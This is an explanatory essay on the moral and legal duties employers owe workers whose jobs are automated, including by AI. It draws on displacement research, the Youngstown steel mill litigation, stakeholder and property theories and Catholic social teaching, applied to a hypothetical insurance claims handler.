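# What employers owe workers whose jobs technology makes unnecessary

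## Job loss from new technology and what it costs the worker

Technological displacement is the loss of a job because a machine or computer program can do the work more cheaply than the person who holds it. Hand-loom weavers lost their livelihoods this way in the nineteenth century, and telephone operators in the twentieth. Insurers and software companies now cite artificial intelligence (AI) as a reason for cutting staff. Usually the employer has broken no written promise and the worker has done nothing wrong. Philosophers, economists and legislators disagree about what the employer owes beyond what the contract requires, and the answer depends largely on how much the worker stands to lose.

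A hypothetical claims handler at an insurance company is 45, has 12 years' service and earns 4,000 a month, in whatever currency. A program can do her work for 30% of the cost. Counting only her pay, the insurer would spend 1,200 a month instead of 4,000 and save 33,600 a year. Her situation is plausible. The US insurer Allstate cited AI as a factor in its staff reductions, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Hemenway's *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers* (2026) reported the company's plans for an AI assistant to serve its policyholders.

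### How a job disappears

A job consists of several tasks, and a new technology usually takes over some of them before it takes over all. An insurance claims handler, for example, reads the claim, checks it against the policy, asks for missing documents, works out a payment and deals with customers who think it is too low. *Automation*, a guide for policymakers (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020), describes technologies that automate such tasks fully or in part, with examples ranging from picking orders in a warehouse to customer service.

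Suppose a program takes on the work that fills 60% of the hours in a department of ten claims handlers, leaving enough for four full-time jobs. The employer can dismiss six people, or keep all ten and process more claims if there is enough demand. It can also offer some of them lower-graded work at lower pay, or move them to other jobs in the company (redeployment). Or it can stop hiring and let the department shrink as people leave and retire (attrition). Management therefore decides whether the program leads to six dismissals or none.

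Whether an employer can offer displaced workers other work depends partly on whether the firm is growing. *Firm-Level Automation* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) used Dutch data and found that automating firms increase both employment and revenue faster than other firms do. Around the time they automate, however, their employment growth slows markedly, both in manufacturing and outside it. The faster overall growth suggests that many employers who automate can offer displaced workers other work. It does not show that automation creates jobs, since firms that are already doing well may be the ones that can afford to automate.

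The law also limits dismissals, though the limits vary widely between countries. Most private-sector employees in the United States work under employment at will, the default rule that either side may end the job at any time without giving a reason. An employer can therefore dismiss a worker simply because software is cheaper. Statutes against discrimination and retaliation create exceptions to the rule, and union contracts commonly require just cause.

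Britain and most of continental Europe have employment protection laws, which restrict dismissal or make it costly. A British employer must have a fair reason to dismiss anyone who has served a qualifying period. One such reason is redundancy, the legal term for dismissal because the job itself has gone. German law is stricter. The employer needs pressing operational grounds, must have no suitable vacancy elsewhere in the company, and must take age, length of service and dependants into account when choosing among comparable staff. Both countries allow an employer to replace a person with a program, but the employer must first show that the job has really gone and follow a procedure.

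The notice period is the time between when an employer tells a worker of the dismissal and when the job ends. Severance pay is money the employer pays because the job ends, and it usually rises with years of service. Here and in the research below, "displacement" on its own means any loss of a job because the work is no longer needed, rather than because of something the worker did. New technology is one of several causes of displacement.

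### How many job cuts employers attribute to AI

The most quoted count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that companies hire to help dismissed staff find new work. The firm adds up the job cuts employers announce and sorts them by the reason given. In November 2026, US employers announced 75,321 cuts and named AI as the reason for 20,992 (28%), Human Resources Director reported. Employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in 2026 through November, and 214,218 since 2023.

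AI's share of announced job cuts rose from under 5% in the first eleven months of 2025 to about 21% in the same months of 2026, partly because cuts for other reasons fell. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), the firm's own summary, put all cuts through November at 692,510, 41% fewer than a year earlier. Insurers, by contrast, announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly figure on record, slightly above the previous peak in November 2008.

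Nobody has verified the reasons behind these numbers, and they could be too high for several reasons. An employer with falling sales may attribute layoffs to AI because investors prefer a company that is automating to one that is losing customers. Long-range plans can also inflate a single month's total. Procter & Gamble, for example, announced in November that it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply workforce by 2030. CME Group (2026) cautions that the monthly report does not separate layoffs due soon from those further off, and some announced cuts never happen. The monthly AI figures also vary far more than the use of any technology could, from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. Announcements by a few large companies can produce swings of that size.

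The count could just as easily be too low, because it relies on what employers announce. They need not announce attrition or vacancies they leave unfilled, so the count misses the fall in hiring of young workers. It also misses small firms that let a few people go without a public statement. A large firm may label its cuts "restructuring" because blaming AI would anger staff, or because a law would require it to declare AI as the cause. A firm that loses business to an automated competitor will truthfully give poor sales as the reason for its job cuts.

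Human Resources Director reports that labour-market data do not yet show AI replacing workers at scale. That is some evidence against the larger claims, but smaller losses are hard to detect in national statistics. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) puts ordinary US layoffs at about 9 million a quarter in 2011. With layoffs at around that level, 142,393 cuts over eleven months would be hard to see even if AI had caused all of them.

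### Lost earnings

Davis and von Wachter write that many, perhaps most, job losses involve little financial hardship. People who haven't been in a job long often find a comparable one within weeks. The research on displacement is instead about people who had held a stable job for years.

The standard starting point is *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), which used Pennsylvania administrative records that combined workers' earnings histories with information about their firms to follow long-serving workers who left distressed firms. Studies of this kind measure loss as the gap between what displaced workers earn and what comparable workers who kept their jobs earn over the same years. In Pennsylvania, the long-term gap averaged 25% a year. It began to open before the workers left, and it varied only slightly with age and sex but more with the local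 labour market and the industry they came from.

It is not obvious why someone with the same skills should earn a quarter less for years after losing a job. The working-paper version of *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) reported substantial losses even among people who found new jobs in similar firms, and concluded that they had lost "some unidentified attribute of the employment relationship". That attribute could plausibly be knowledge of one company's systems and customers, pay that rises with seniority, or a good match that took years to find. A worker can take none of these to the next employer. If this explanation is right, the claims handler would also lose the advantages she built up over her 12 years.

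Pennsylvania in the early 1980s was an industrial state in a deep recession, so the 25% figure might reflect an unusually bad time and place. Davis and von Wachter tested this with US Social Security earnings records from 1974 to 2008. They counted a man as displaced if he had worked at least three years for an employer with 50 or more people and left while it was shrinking by at least 30% over two years, with no quick recovery. For each displacement year, they compared displaced men aged 50 or younger with similar men who stayed in their jobs that year and the next two. They adjusted for age, fixed differences between individuals, and the different earnings trends of high and low earners.

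Men displaced while the economy was expanding earned 25% less in the first year than they otherwise would have, and about 10% less even ten to twenty years later. For men displaced in recessions the shortfall was 39% in the first year and still 15% to 20% after a decade or two. To express each path as one sum, the two economists added up the losses over 20 years and discounted later ones:

Loss = Σ (s = 1 to 10) δ(s) / (1 + r)^(s−1) + Σ (s = 11 to 20) δ(10) × (1 − λ)^(s−10) / (1 + r)^(s−1)

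Here δ(s) is the average loss in year s, counting the year of displacement as year 1. The discount rate r is 5%, and λ is the yearly rate at which the loss fades after year 10. Dividing the sum by average annual earnings before displacement gives the loss in years of pay. The loss averaged 1.7 years of pay overall, 1.6 in expansions and 2.5 in recessions. It was 1.1 years when the national unemployment rate at the time of displacement was below 5%, and 2.8 years when the rate was 8% or more.

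The comparison would overstate the loss from displacement if employers dismissed people whose earnings were about to stagnate anyway. In earlier work with Jae Song and Joyce Manchester, von Wachter checked for this by comparing everyone at firms with mass layoffs, including those who stayed, with everyone at other firms, so that the employer's choice of individuals could not affect the estimate. The results were very similar. The choice of comparison group matters more. Including people who left firms without mass layoffs lowers the estimated loss by about a quarter. The median loss was about as large as the mean, so the average is not the result of a few very large losses.

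These losses are much larger than economic theory predicts. Davis and von Wachter ran several leading models of unemployment, and the largest loss any of them produced was less than a quarter of the loss in the data. In such models a dismissed worker searches for a while, finds another job and soon recovers nearly all of what they lost. Using these models to argue that replacing workers does little harm means relying on the part of them that fits the data worst.

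Mass layoffs differ from automation, however. An employer making mass layoffs is often failing, while one that buys a program may be thriving and may need to let only a few people go. The most direct evidence on automation comes from a Dutch study, *What happens to workers at firms that automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025), which combined records on individual workers with a measure of their firms' spending on automation. Firms tend to spend on automation in bursts, so the researchers could track workers before and after a burst and compare them with similar workers whose firms had not yet had one. After a burst, workers already at the firm became more likely to leave. Over five years they lost wage income equal to 9% of one year's earnings, with larger losses for older workers and in smaller firms. Investment in ordinary computers had no such effect.

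The Dutch figure of nine per cent of a year's pay is small beside Davis and von Wachter's 1.7 years, but it is an average over all the workers who were there when the firm automated, most of whom kept their jobs. If, for illustration, automation pushed out one in ten and those people bore the whole loss, each would have lost nine-tenths of a year's pay within five years. *Automatic Reaction* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, is consistent with this. It reports that automation displaces far fewer people than mass layoffs do, and does so more gradually. Wage rates hardly changed, and the loss came from days without work. Benefits made up only part of it, and workers with long service bore more than their share.

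The 2020 draft of *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, by Bessen, Goos and colleagues, has two limits that matter for the claims handler. Its data run from 2000 to 2016, before programs could read a claim file and draft the reply, and they exclude the financial sector, which includes insurance.

### Health and family

Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the records of Pennsylvania workers from the 1970s and 1980s to death records up to 2006. Among men with long service, the death rate in the year after displacement was 50% to 100% higher than expected without displacement. The effect shrank quickly, but twenty years later the annual risk of death was still 10% to 15% higher. These are proportional increases on a low base. If 4 men in 1,000 would otherwise have died in a given year, 6 to 8 would die in the first year after displacement.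 If the higher risk lasted for life, it would reduce a displaced man's life expectancy by 1 to 1.5 years.

Davis and von Wachter call Pennsylvania a very bad case because earnings losses there were so large, and they expect smaller effects in most other times and places. But researchers have also found higher death rates after displacement in Sweden and Norway, which have generous welfare states. A Dutch study of older men, *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality*, estimated that losing a job when a firm closed raised the chance of dying within five years by 0.6 percentage points. It accounted for earlier death rates at the same firms, in case failing firms employ sicker people, and linked the effect to stress and changes in lifestyle. All these numerical estimates are for men, so applying them to a 45-year-old woman is guesswork.

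Job loss also harms workers' families. Davis and von Wachter review research in which children did worse at school after a parent lost a job, and in which a lasting fall in a father's earnings reduced what his sons could later expect to earn.

### An estimate for the claims handler

No study covers a 45-year-old woman whose employer, an insurer, replaces her with an AI program, so the table applies the closest available results to her pay of 48,000 a year.

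| Evidence | Loss in years of pay | Her loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bessen and colleagues: average worker at an automating firm, over 5 years | 0.09 | 4,300 |
| Davis and von Wachter: men, unemployment below 5% | 1.06 | 51,000 |
| Same study: women, expansions | 1.3 | 62,000 |
| Same study: men aged 41 to 50, expansions, over 15 years | 1.7 | 82,000 |
| Same study: men with 6 or more years' service, expansions | 1.8 | 86,000 |
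| Same study: women, recessions | 3.3 | 158,000 |
| Jacobson and colleagues: 25% a year, extended over 20 years and discounted at 5% | 3.3 | 157,000 |

The Dutch figure is too low for her because it includes workers who kept their jobs, and we are assuming she loses hers. The Pennsylvania figure is probably too high for normal times because it is calculated as if a loss from a severe slump never fades. That leaves a range of roughly 50,000 to 85,000 outside a recession.

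Her loss would probably be above the bottom of that range, even though US unemployment was only 4% in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Most of the years with unemployment below 5% in Davis and von Wachter's data belong to the boom of the late 1990s, when employers badly needed staff, whereas in November 2026 they cut a net 6,000 jobs. Her long service also raises the estimate. So does the prospect of other insurers buying similar programs, because displaced workers do markedly better when they quickly find a stable job in their old industry. The estimate is lowered somewhat by the fact that people who leave firms without a mass layoff lose less on average, though that group includes people who quit for something better.

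The result for women in expansions, 1.3 years of pay or about 62,000, is a sensible working figure for her loss. It leaves out unemployment benefits, which would replace part of the loss, and any harm to her health, which would add to it. The insurer saves 2,800 a month by replacing her, so its savings would match her whole loss in a little under two years. If she lost her job in a recession, it would take nearly five years.

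## Whether an employer owes more than the contract says

When the insurer replaces the claims handler, her contract may entitle her to little beyond pay to her last day and a few weeks' notice. She agreed to those terms and the insurer has kept them, so anyone who thinks it owes her more must explain why. Some explanations are based on her 12 years there, including what managers said, the skills she built up, and the plans she made because the job seemed safe. These would create a special obligation, a duty to particular people because of a relationship. Other explanations are based on the size of the harm or the moral importance of work, and would also cover someone hired last year.

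### Why an employer might owe nothing more

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known argument for stopping at the contract in a 1970 essay, "The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits". In outline:

1. A company's managers work for its owners, the shareholders.
2. Someone who looks after other people's money should use it as they wish. Shareholders generally want as much profit as the law and ordinary ethical custom allow.
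3. A manager who gives a displaced worker more than the law, the contract and the company's own interest require is spending shareholders' money on a social aim of the manager's choosing.
4. That amounts to a tax, and only governments that answer to voters should levy taxes.

On this view, the insurer's managers may offer severance pay if it helps them recruit and keep staff, but not merely because the claims handler needs it. A sole owner could offer it out of generosity.

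The third step is the weak one. A manager who pays a supplier's invoice isn't taxing the shareholders, because the company owes the money. If something in the claims handler's 12 years created a debt, paying her isn't a tax on them either. Friedman gives managers a good reason not to be charitable with other people's money, but the dispute is over whether severance pay is charity. His defenders can answer that unwritten debts are so vague that a manager could pass off any gift as one. That worry is reasonable, and it favours claims that a manager can state clearly and put a figure on.

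US law also gives managers more discretion than the essay suggests. Courts rarely second-guess directors' business decisions, and many states have statutes that let directors consider employees' interests. The statutes don't require them to, so a board can also lawfully pay the claims handler nothing extra.

*In Defense of the Contract at Will*, by the legal scholar Richard Epstein (1984), argues for employment at will from the worker's side as well as the employer's. Epstein concluded that fairness and the rule's effect on people's welfare or wealth both strongly favour it, and that its effect on distribution does too, if that offers any guidance. He argued that adults may choose their own terms and that either side can leave. A worker whose boss behaves badly can quit, while an employer who dismisses good people for no reason loses their work and gets a bad name. The rule also costs little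 to administer, because no judge has to decide whether a reason was good enough.

Epstein measures the benefits of the contract at the time the parties make it. He would therefore ask whether employment at will was a good deal for the claims handler when she was 33 and looking for work, regardless of how badly it turned out for her at 45.

After 12 years, the freedom to leave protects the insurer more than the claims handler. If she quits, the insurer has to replace one of its ten claims handlers, but if it dismisses her, she loses about 1.3 years' pay. Epstein could reply that she might have bargained for severance pay at the start, as executives do, and that workers who don't ask for it presumably prefer higher wages. But an applicant who asks about severance at the interview looks like someone who expects to need it, and an employer who offers unusual security may attract the people most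 likely to need it. Both sides may therefore leave severance out of the contract even when both would gain from including it.

A related argument is that wages already pay for the risk of dismissal. Adam Smith observed in *The Wealth of Nations* that wages vary with how steady the work is. If workers avoid insecure jobs, employers must pay more to fill them, and a worker who has taken the extra pay for years can't fairly demand compensation when she is dismissed. Suppose the claims handler faced a 1% chance each year of a dismissal that would cost her 62,000. Fair extra pay would be 620 a year, or 1.3% of her salary, and she would have collected 7,440 over 12 years.

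That sum is far less than her loss, but it doesn't need to match it, because a premium for bearing a risk is always much smaller than the loss itself. A better objection is that she could not have used the premium to buy insurance, because hardly anyone sells private cover against a long-term fall in earnings. Her starting salary also could not have included much for a risk that neither side foresaw, since few people in 2014 expected a program to do her job. The argument that pay already compensates for the risk is much stronger for someone hired today. If an insurer tells new claims handlers that a program may soon replace them, and pays them more because of it, it owes them less if they are replaced.

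### Unwritten understandings

An implicit contract is an unwritten understanding that both sides act on, such as security in return for effort. The economists Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers used the idea in "Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers" (1988) to explain some of the money investors make by taking over companies. An employer may pay young workers less than their work is worth and older workers more, so that people stay and work hard for the later reward. Workers accept this if they trust the managers. A new owner who never made that promise can cut wages or dismiss the older staff, and keep the money they would have received. Part of the gain from such a takeover is a transfer from workers to shareholders rather than new wealth.

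An employer that automates can make the same gain without a takeover. Suppose the insurer paid the claims handler 300 a month less than her work was worth for her first ten years, on the understanding that it would pay her 300 a month more than its worth for the next ten. Leaving interest aside, she gave up 36,000. When she leaves after two years of the higher pay, she has recovered 7,200 and is still 28,800 short. Of the 2,800 a month the insurer saves by replacing her, only 2,500 comes from the program being cheaper than her work, and the other 300 comes from no longer repaying her.

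The insurer could object that any understanding protected her only from being dismissed on a manager's whim, not from being replaced by a better machine. That may well be right about her job, but she still has a claim to the 28,800 because she has already done the work it was meant to reward. Similarly, a borrower who finds a cheaper way to run a business still has to repay the loan. An implicit contract of this kind therefore supports a payment but doesn't prevent the insurer from installing the program.

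Economists often expect reputation to enforce these understandings, since an employer who cheats older staff will struggle to hire younger ones. Reputation is weakest when an employer automates a whole occupation, so a moral or legal duty matters more there. An insurer that never means to hire another claims handler has little reason to care what future claims handlers think of it. It still faces some restraint, because staff in other departments will notice how it treats the claims handlers it no longer needs.

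The business ethicist Harry Van Buren argued in "The Bindingness of Social and Psychological Contracts" (2000) that such expectations can morally bind employers when they downsize, whether or not a court would enforce them. In practice, the expectations are hard to prove. Pay scales that rise steeply with service, a handbook that stresses long careers, or a record of avoiding dismissals in earlier slumps would all be evidence. If the claims handler's pay rose only with prices and nobody ever mentioned security, she has little evidence. Employers can avoid the duty in future by telling staff plainly that their jobs are insecure, though that would not cancel what people have already earned.

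### Skills that only one employer needs

In *Ownership and Control* (1995), the economist Margaret Blair argued that workers who learn things useful only to one employer have made an investment, which they lose if the company lets them go. She was challenging a claim often made by defenders of shareholders' rights, that shareholders deserve the profits because they bear the risk, getting only what is left after everyone else receives a fixed payment. Shareholders can also spread their risk across hundreds of companies, which is harder for workers, who usually have only one job.

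How much she has invested depends on who paid for her training. If the insurer taught her its systems in working hours at full pay, it bore most of the cost and also loses its investment. If she accepted lower pay while learning, or turned down jobs elsewhere because her knowledge was worth more where she was, she bore part of the cost herself.

Even then, investors in obsolete things don't usually get their money back. Shareholders in fax machine makers had no claim on anyone when customers stopped buying the machines. The claims handler's position differs because the insurer that encouraged her investment also profits from making it worthless, and chooses when to do so. That gives the insurer a strong reason to warn her early, though it doesn't show that she should get all of her investment back. With early warning, she can stop learning systems that will soon be gone and start learning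 something she can use elsewhere.

### Stakeholder theory

Stakeholder theory is the view that managers have duties to everyone with a substantial stake in the company, including employees, customers and suppliers as well as shareholders. The philosopher John Orlando complained in *The Fourth Wave* (1999) that business ethicists had spent years debating whether managers have such duties but had given managers almost no guidance on particular decisions. He applied the debate to downsizing and argued that it is morally contentious in many cases. He was considering profitable companies as well as failing ones. While he was writing in 1998, Xerox announced 10,000 job cuts in a year when its profits had risen 20%.

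One stakeholder argument against such cuts is that shareholders can't make a wrongful act permissible by hiring managers to do it. If it would be wrong for shareholders to harm someone for a small gain, it is wrong for managers to do it for them. Dismissal can do grave harm, and the gain to each shareholder may be tiny. If the insurer has 100 million shares, the 33,600 a year it saves by replacing the claims handler comes to about a thirtieth of a cent per share. Many philosophers doubt that a large number of trivial gains can justify a serious loss to one person.

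Most of the benefit of technical progress, however, has come from adding up small gains. Replacing one telephone operator with an automatic exchange saved callers almost nothing, but calls would never have become cheap if companies had refused every such trade. Critics also say that a manager who answers to everybody can excuse any decision by naming whichever group it helped. That is a fair criticism of using the theory to decide whether the insurer should buy the program, but it matters less for how the insurer should treat the claims handler afterwards. Shareholders could cover her whole expected loss from less than two years' savings and still gain. A narrower dispute remains over how much of the saving she should get. A wider principle, that those who gain from progress should compensate those who lose, would apply to customers and taxpayers as well as her employer.

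### The job as a kind of property

In *Lloyd v Brassey* (1969), a case about redundancy payments, the English judge Lord Denning said that a long-serving worker had "an accrued right in his job" that gained value with the years. He compared the payment to what a company director gets for loss of office. The idea is that the law requires the state to compensate an owner whose house it takes, and a job held for decades may matter to its holder as much as a house.

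A job is an unusual kind of property, though, because the claims handler can't sell it or leave it to her children, and it lasts only as long as someone else keeps paying her. If owning it meant she could refuse to give it up, the insurer would have to keep buying work it no longer needed. But ownership can also mean only that she is entitled to payment when someone takes the job away, which is what Denning had in mind. Under that rule, an employer may still end the job but must pay for doing so. The job can count as property in this sense even though she can't sell it, since plenty of pension rights can't be sold either.

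Steelworkers in Youngstown, Ohio, made a much bolder version of the claim in 1980, when they asked the courts to stop their employer from closing two mills.

### What the company told the Youngstown steelworkers

The United States Steel Corporation had made steel at its Ohio Works since 1901 and at its McDonald Works since 1918. The two mills employed 3,500 people. Staughton Lynd, one of the workers' lawyers in the case, writes in *Remembering Local 1330* (2011) that all of Youngstown's steel came from antiquated open-hearth furnaces. Imports and energy costs also hurt the mills.

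In August 1977 the company's national management drafted a letter telling the workers that most operations would end over the coming months. Two local managers, William Ashton and William Kirwan, went to headquarters in Pittsburgh to ask for another chance, and the company never sent the letter. On 1 September Ashton recorded a message for the "hot line", a telephone system inside the mills. He said there were "no immediate plans" for a permanent shutdown, but that the mills' survival was "absolutely dependent upon their being profit-makers".

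Over the next two years workers heard encouraging news and an occasional warning. In January 1978 a reporter asked the chairman, Edgar Speer, whether the mills would have to close at some point, and he answered "Yup." The next day Kirwan said on the hot line that the timing of any closure depended on profitability. In April he announced the first monthly profit in a long time. That month a company spokesman told the press that management had repeatedly said the works would stay open if they became profitable, and added, "Well, now they are profitable." By June 1979 David Roderick had succeeded Speer as chairman. He said on television that the Youngstown operation was "in the black" and that the company had no plans to shut it.

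The workers did what management asked. They took on combined jobs, and some moved to afternoon shifts to cut the company's electricity bill, which left them less time with their families. Their unions accepted changes they could have contested. Kirwan ran a campaign to outdo the company's newer plant in Texas, and when Youngstown won, a ten-foot cow with the slogan "We Beat Texas" travelled from the mill to a celebration dinner.

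Some also made personal financial decisions. LeRoy Benson considered leaving in June 1979, once he had qualified for a pension, but his foreman told him he had a secure future, and in October he bought a house. Michael Meser saw Roderick on television and chose a $2,000-a-year college for his son instead of one where tuition would have been free. Frank Georges bought a house on 27 November and heard about the shutdown on the car radio as he drove home from the bank.

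### Why the courts rejected the workers' claims

The workers sued in December 1979, asking the court to keep the mills open or make the company sell to them. The company then moved the closing date up to before the trial. District Judge Thomas Lambros (1980), in *United Steel Workers, Etc. v. US Steel Corp*, temporarily blocked the closure, heard five days of evidence and rejected each of the main claims.

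The contract claim failed because nobody with authority to bind the corporation had agreed to keep the mills open. Under Ohio law, such a commitment generally had to come from the board of directors or someone it had empowered. The workers had also never promised to make the mills profitable. At most they had an offer that they could accept only by making the mills profitable.

Promissory estoppel gave them a better chance. Under this doctrine a court can enforce a promise without an ordinary contract if the person who made it should have expected others to act on it, they did so, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. Lambros read the hot-line messages several times, trying to hear them as a steelworker would have. He found no promise in them, because a statement that unprofitable mills will close does not imply that profitable mills will stay open. He thought a reasonable listener would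 have understood that headquarters wanted to close the mills but that higher output might persuade it to keep them open.

The logic is sound for most of the messages but less convincing for the spokesman's statement that management had repeatedly said the works would stay open if profitable. Lambros gave little weight to remarks to the media, especially by public relations staff, but the June 1979 assurance came from Roderick, the chairman. However, Roderick had spoken of the company's present plans, which can change without anyone breaking a promise.

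Lambros also found that the mills weren't profitable. Their revenue exceeded the direct costs of making steel by $24.9 million in 1977, $41.8 million in 1978 and $32.6 million in 1979, and the forecast for 1980 was $32.4 million. Those figures left out depreciation, selling expenses, administration and taxes. After fixed costs, the 1980 forecast was a loss of $9.4 million. Lambros saw no bad faith in how the company calculated profit and declined to substitute his own method.

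In the appeal, *Local 1330, United Steel Workers of America v. United States Steel Corporation*, Chief Judge George Edwards (1980) accepted that local management had run a major campaign to save the mills and that employees had "responded wholeheartedly". Nobody seriously disputed what the managers had said or what the workers had done. The workers pointed out that local managers had used the narrower measure of profit both when they set the target and when they announced success. Edwards answered that any company with several plants could soon go bankrupt if it used that measure, and that workers couldn't reasonably expect it to keep mills open on that basis.

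Edwards was surely right that the company could not run the mills at a loss indefinitely. But the workers had worked toward the target their managers set. It would be fairer to separate what they could expect for the future from what they had lost by believing what they were told. Benson's house and Meser's tuition fees are losses from believing what they were told, and a court could compensate them without making the company keep the mills open. The workers asked for much more than that, and without a definite promise they got neither what they asked for nor compensation for these losses.

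Judge Lambros suggested the property claim himself. At a hearing before the trial, he said that people in the valley had planned their "lives and destinies" around steel, and that a property right seemed to have arisen from the long relationship. He said the right perhaps could not force the company to stay, but might prevent it from leaving the area in "a state of waste". The workers added the claim to their suit and asked that the company count the cost of rehabilitating themselves and the community as part of the cost of closing.

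In his ruling Lambros still thought that the company should not be permitted to leave Youngstown devastated, but he could find no law that recognised a right to prevent this. Neither could Edwards, whose court had already rejected a claim by a man called Charland. Charland had worked for the appliance maker Norge for 30 years when it moved his plant from Michigan to Arkansas. He could follow the plant as a new employee, without his seniority or pension rights, or sign away all claims for $1,500. Edwards wrote that if workers were to have rights against plant closures, legislatures would have to create them.

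The workers' only surviving claim was that the company had broken antitrust law by refusing to sell the mills to any competitor with a government subsidy. Lambros had dismissed it because the workers had no financed offer to make, but the appeal court sent it back for further hearing. Money was the larger obstacle. Lynd estimated that any of the closed mills in the valley would have cost perhaps $20 million to buy and at least $200 million to modernise. The federal government had set aside $100 million in loan guarantees for steelmakers nationwide.

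The workers were left with the severance pay in their union contract, which was four weeks' pay after three years' service, rising to eight weeks' after ten. Eight weeks is about 15% of a year's pay, less than a tenth of the average loss that Davis and von Wachter later estimated for displaced men. The company tore the mills down, and other mills in the area closed too. Rogers reports in *Dead Man's Town* (2011) that Youngstown's population had fallen more than 60% from its postwar peak by 2011, and that mental health admissions and domestic violence rose sharply after the closures.

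### Singer's argument that the workers should have won

The property scholar Joseph Singer argued in "The Reliance Interest in Property" (1988) that Lambros could have found the property right in existing common law. A reliance interest is a claim someone has because they reasonably arranged their life around another's conduct or promise. In "The Reliance Interest in Property Revisited" (2011), Singer returned to the case and his own doubts about the argument.

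Singer starts from the fact that owners never have absolute rights, and have fewer once they let other people onto their property. Landlords, for example, must meet standards that their leases don't mention. Courts and legislatures also impose minimum terms on contracts to prevent unfair dealing, whatever the parties wrote. So the company could not settle the matter by pointing out that it owned the mills and had kept to the union contract. Generations of workers had helped run those mills and planned their lives around them, with the company's encouragement. In Singer's view, a long relationship of that kind can create property rights for people other than the owner.

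Singer thinks the courts went wrong by treating the claim as a demand that plants never close. The remedies he proposed were narrower. A court could have given the union or the town a right of first refusal, the right to buy the mills at market value before the company disposed of them some other way. Or the town could have used eminent domain, the power to take property for public purposes with compensation, and passed the mills to the union or another employer. Either way, the company would have received a fair price.

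His argument risks being circular. The workers' reliance deserves protection only if it was reasonable, but whether it was reasonable depends partly on whether the law would protect it. A steelworker who asked a lawyer in 1979 would have learned that the company could close the mills whenever it liked. One way to avoid the circularity is to ask who encouraged the reliance and who could most easily have prevented it. Managers knew that headquarters had drafted a closure letter in 1977, but the workers apparently did not. The company would have lost little by telling them plainly how near the mills had come to closing, though they might have put in less of the extra effort it was hoping for.

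Singer now calls his argument "more utopian than realistic", since even a sympathetic judge would not adopt it. He welcomes the law Congress passed in 1988 requiring notice of many plant closures, but says it doesn't make companies consider externalities, the harm their decisions do to others. He also thinks property law has since become less favorable to his argument. Ohio now prohibits taking property to transfer it to another private owner unless the property is "blighted", which a sound but empty factory probably isn't.

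States and towns kept bringing similar cases. Russell, who represented West Virginia and its governor in one of them, complained that corporate restructuring affects communities but rarely shareholders. In 1993 a Michigan trial judge ordered General Motors not to move car production out of its Willow Run plant, because the company had won local tax relief while holding out the prospect of jobs. The state's appeal court reversed the order within months, finding that the company's statements expressed the usual hopes of a business seeking tax relief and were not a promise.

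### Catholic social teaching

In Catholic teaching on work, employers have a duty to workers that doesn't depend on anything a manager said. Leo XIII wrote in the encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891) that a wage can be unjust even if the worker freely agreed to it, because people who need to eat will accept bad terms. In *Laborem Exercens* (1981), John Paul II held that labour has priority over capital, since capital is only an instrument and work is something a person does.

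The theologian Germain Grisez applied this tradition to automation when an engineer asked him, *Is it morally wrong to increase efficiency at the cost of jobs?* The engineer's studies showed employers how to replace telephone operators, data entry clerks and cashiers, often recovering the cost within a few years. Grisez saw nothing wrong with the engineer's work itself, because doing the same job with less labour spares people drudgery and frees them for other things. He treated the harm to dismissed workers as a side effect, since managers intend to cut the payroll but hardly intend those workers to stay unemployed. In his view, an employer may accept a bad side effect only if doing so is fair to the people who suffer it.

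From this Grisez derives a limited duty to reassign displaced workers, retrain them or try to help them find other jobs. Workers, in turn, should save if they can and keep their skills useful, and those who neglect to do so share the blame for their hardship. But many who have done their best still suffer badly, and public authorities must help those who need more than employers and private agencies can provide. Grisez expects more caution in poor countries, where automation saves less in wages and dismissal probably does more harm. The engineer should press employers to treat people fairly, and might have to resign over an especially grave injustice if resigning could prevent it.

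The limits are the most debatable part. Grisez argues that a company also has duties to its other employees, customers, suppliers and investors, so it need help displaced workers only as far as a reasonable budget for employee benefits allows. That seems too narrow when dismissing the worker saves the money needed to help her. The insurer could retrain the claims handler out of the 33,600 a year it saves, without touching her former colleagues' benefits. His limit fits much better when a struggling employer has to automate to survive and may have nothing to spare.

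A reader who rejects the theology can still accept most of this argument. It requires only that work matters to people beyond the pay, and that it is unfair to leave someone with a serious loss when those who gain from it could cheaply reduce it.

### What each argument would give the claims handler

| Ground | What must be true in her case | What the insurer would owe |
|---|---|---|
| The contract is enough | The insurer has kept its terms and obeyed the law | Contractual and statutory notice and pay |
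| Wages cover the risk | She knew the risk and her pay reflected it | Nothing further |
| Implicit contract | She accepted lower pay early on in return for higher pay later | The part still unpaid: 28,800 in the example |
| Skills specific to the insurer | She bore some of the cost of acquiring them | Early warning, and retraining or a payment that reflects her investment |
| Stakeholder theory | Her loss is serious and the insurer can afford to reduce it | A real search for alternatives, and a share of the savings |
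| Property in the job | She has long service | A payment that rises with her years there |
| Reliance | Managers encouraged her to think the job was safe, and she acted on it | Honest information, and the cost of plans she made as a result |
| Catholic teaching | She faces hardship despite reasonable efforts of her own | Another job, retraining or help finding work, within the insurer's means |

Reliance would give her the clearest claim if the facts supported it. Suppose her director told the team in June that their jobs were safe, although the board had already approved the program, and she took out a mortgage in October. The insurer couldn't use the defence that succeeded in Youngstown, because her department wasn't losing money. A US court would still look for a definite promise, and "your jobs are safe" might not be definite enough. Morally, the director's knowledge matters more than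 the exact words. Singer's right to buy the workplace would do nothing for her, because she has no use for an insurer's claims software.

If nobody said anything to the worker about job security and her pay never rose with service, the arguments from reliance and the implicit contract don't apply. Her claim would then rest on the harm she suffers, her long service and any skills she can't use elsewhere. These justify help and some compensation, though they leave the amount fairly open. None of the arguments gives her good grounds for keeping the job indefinitely once the work has gone, though an argument from loyalty might.

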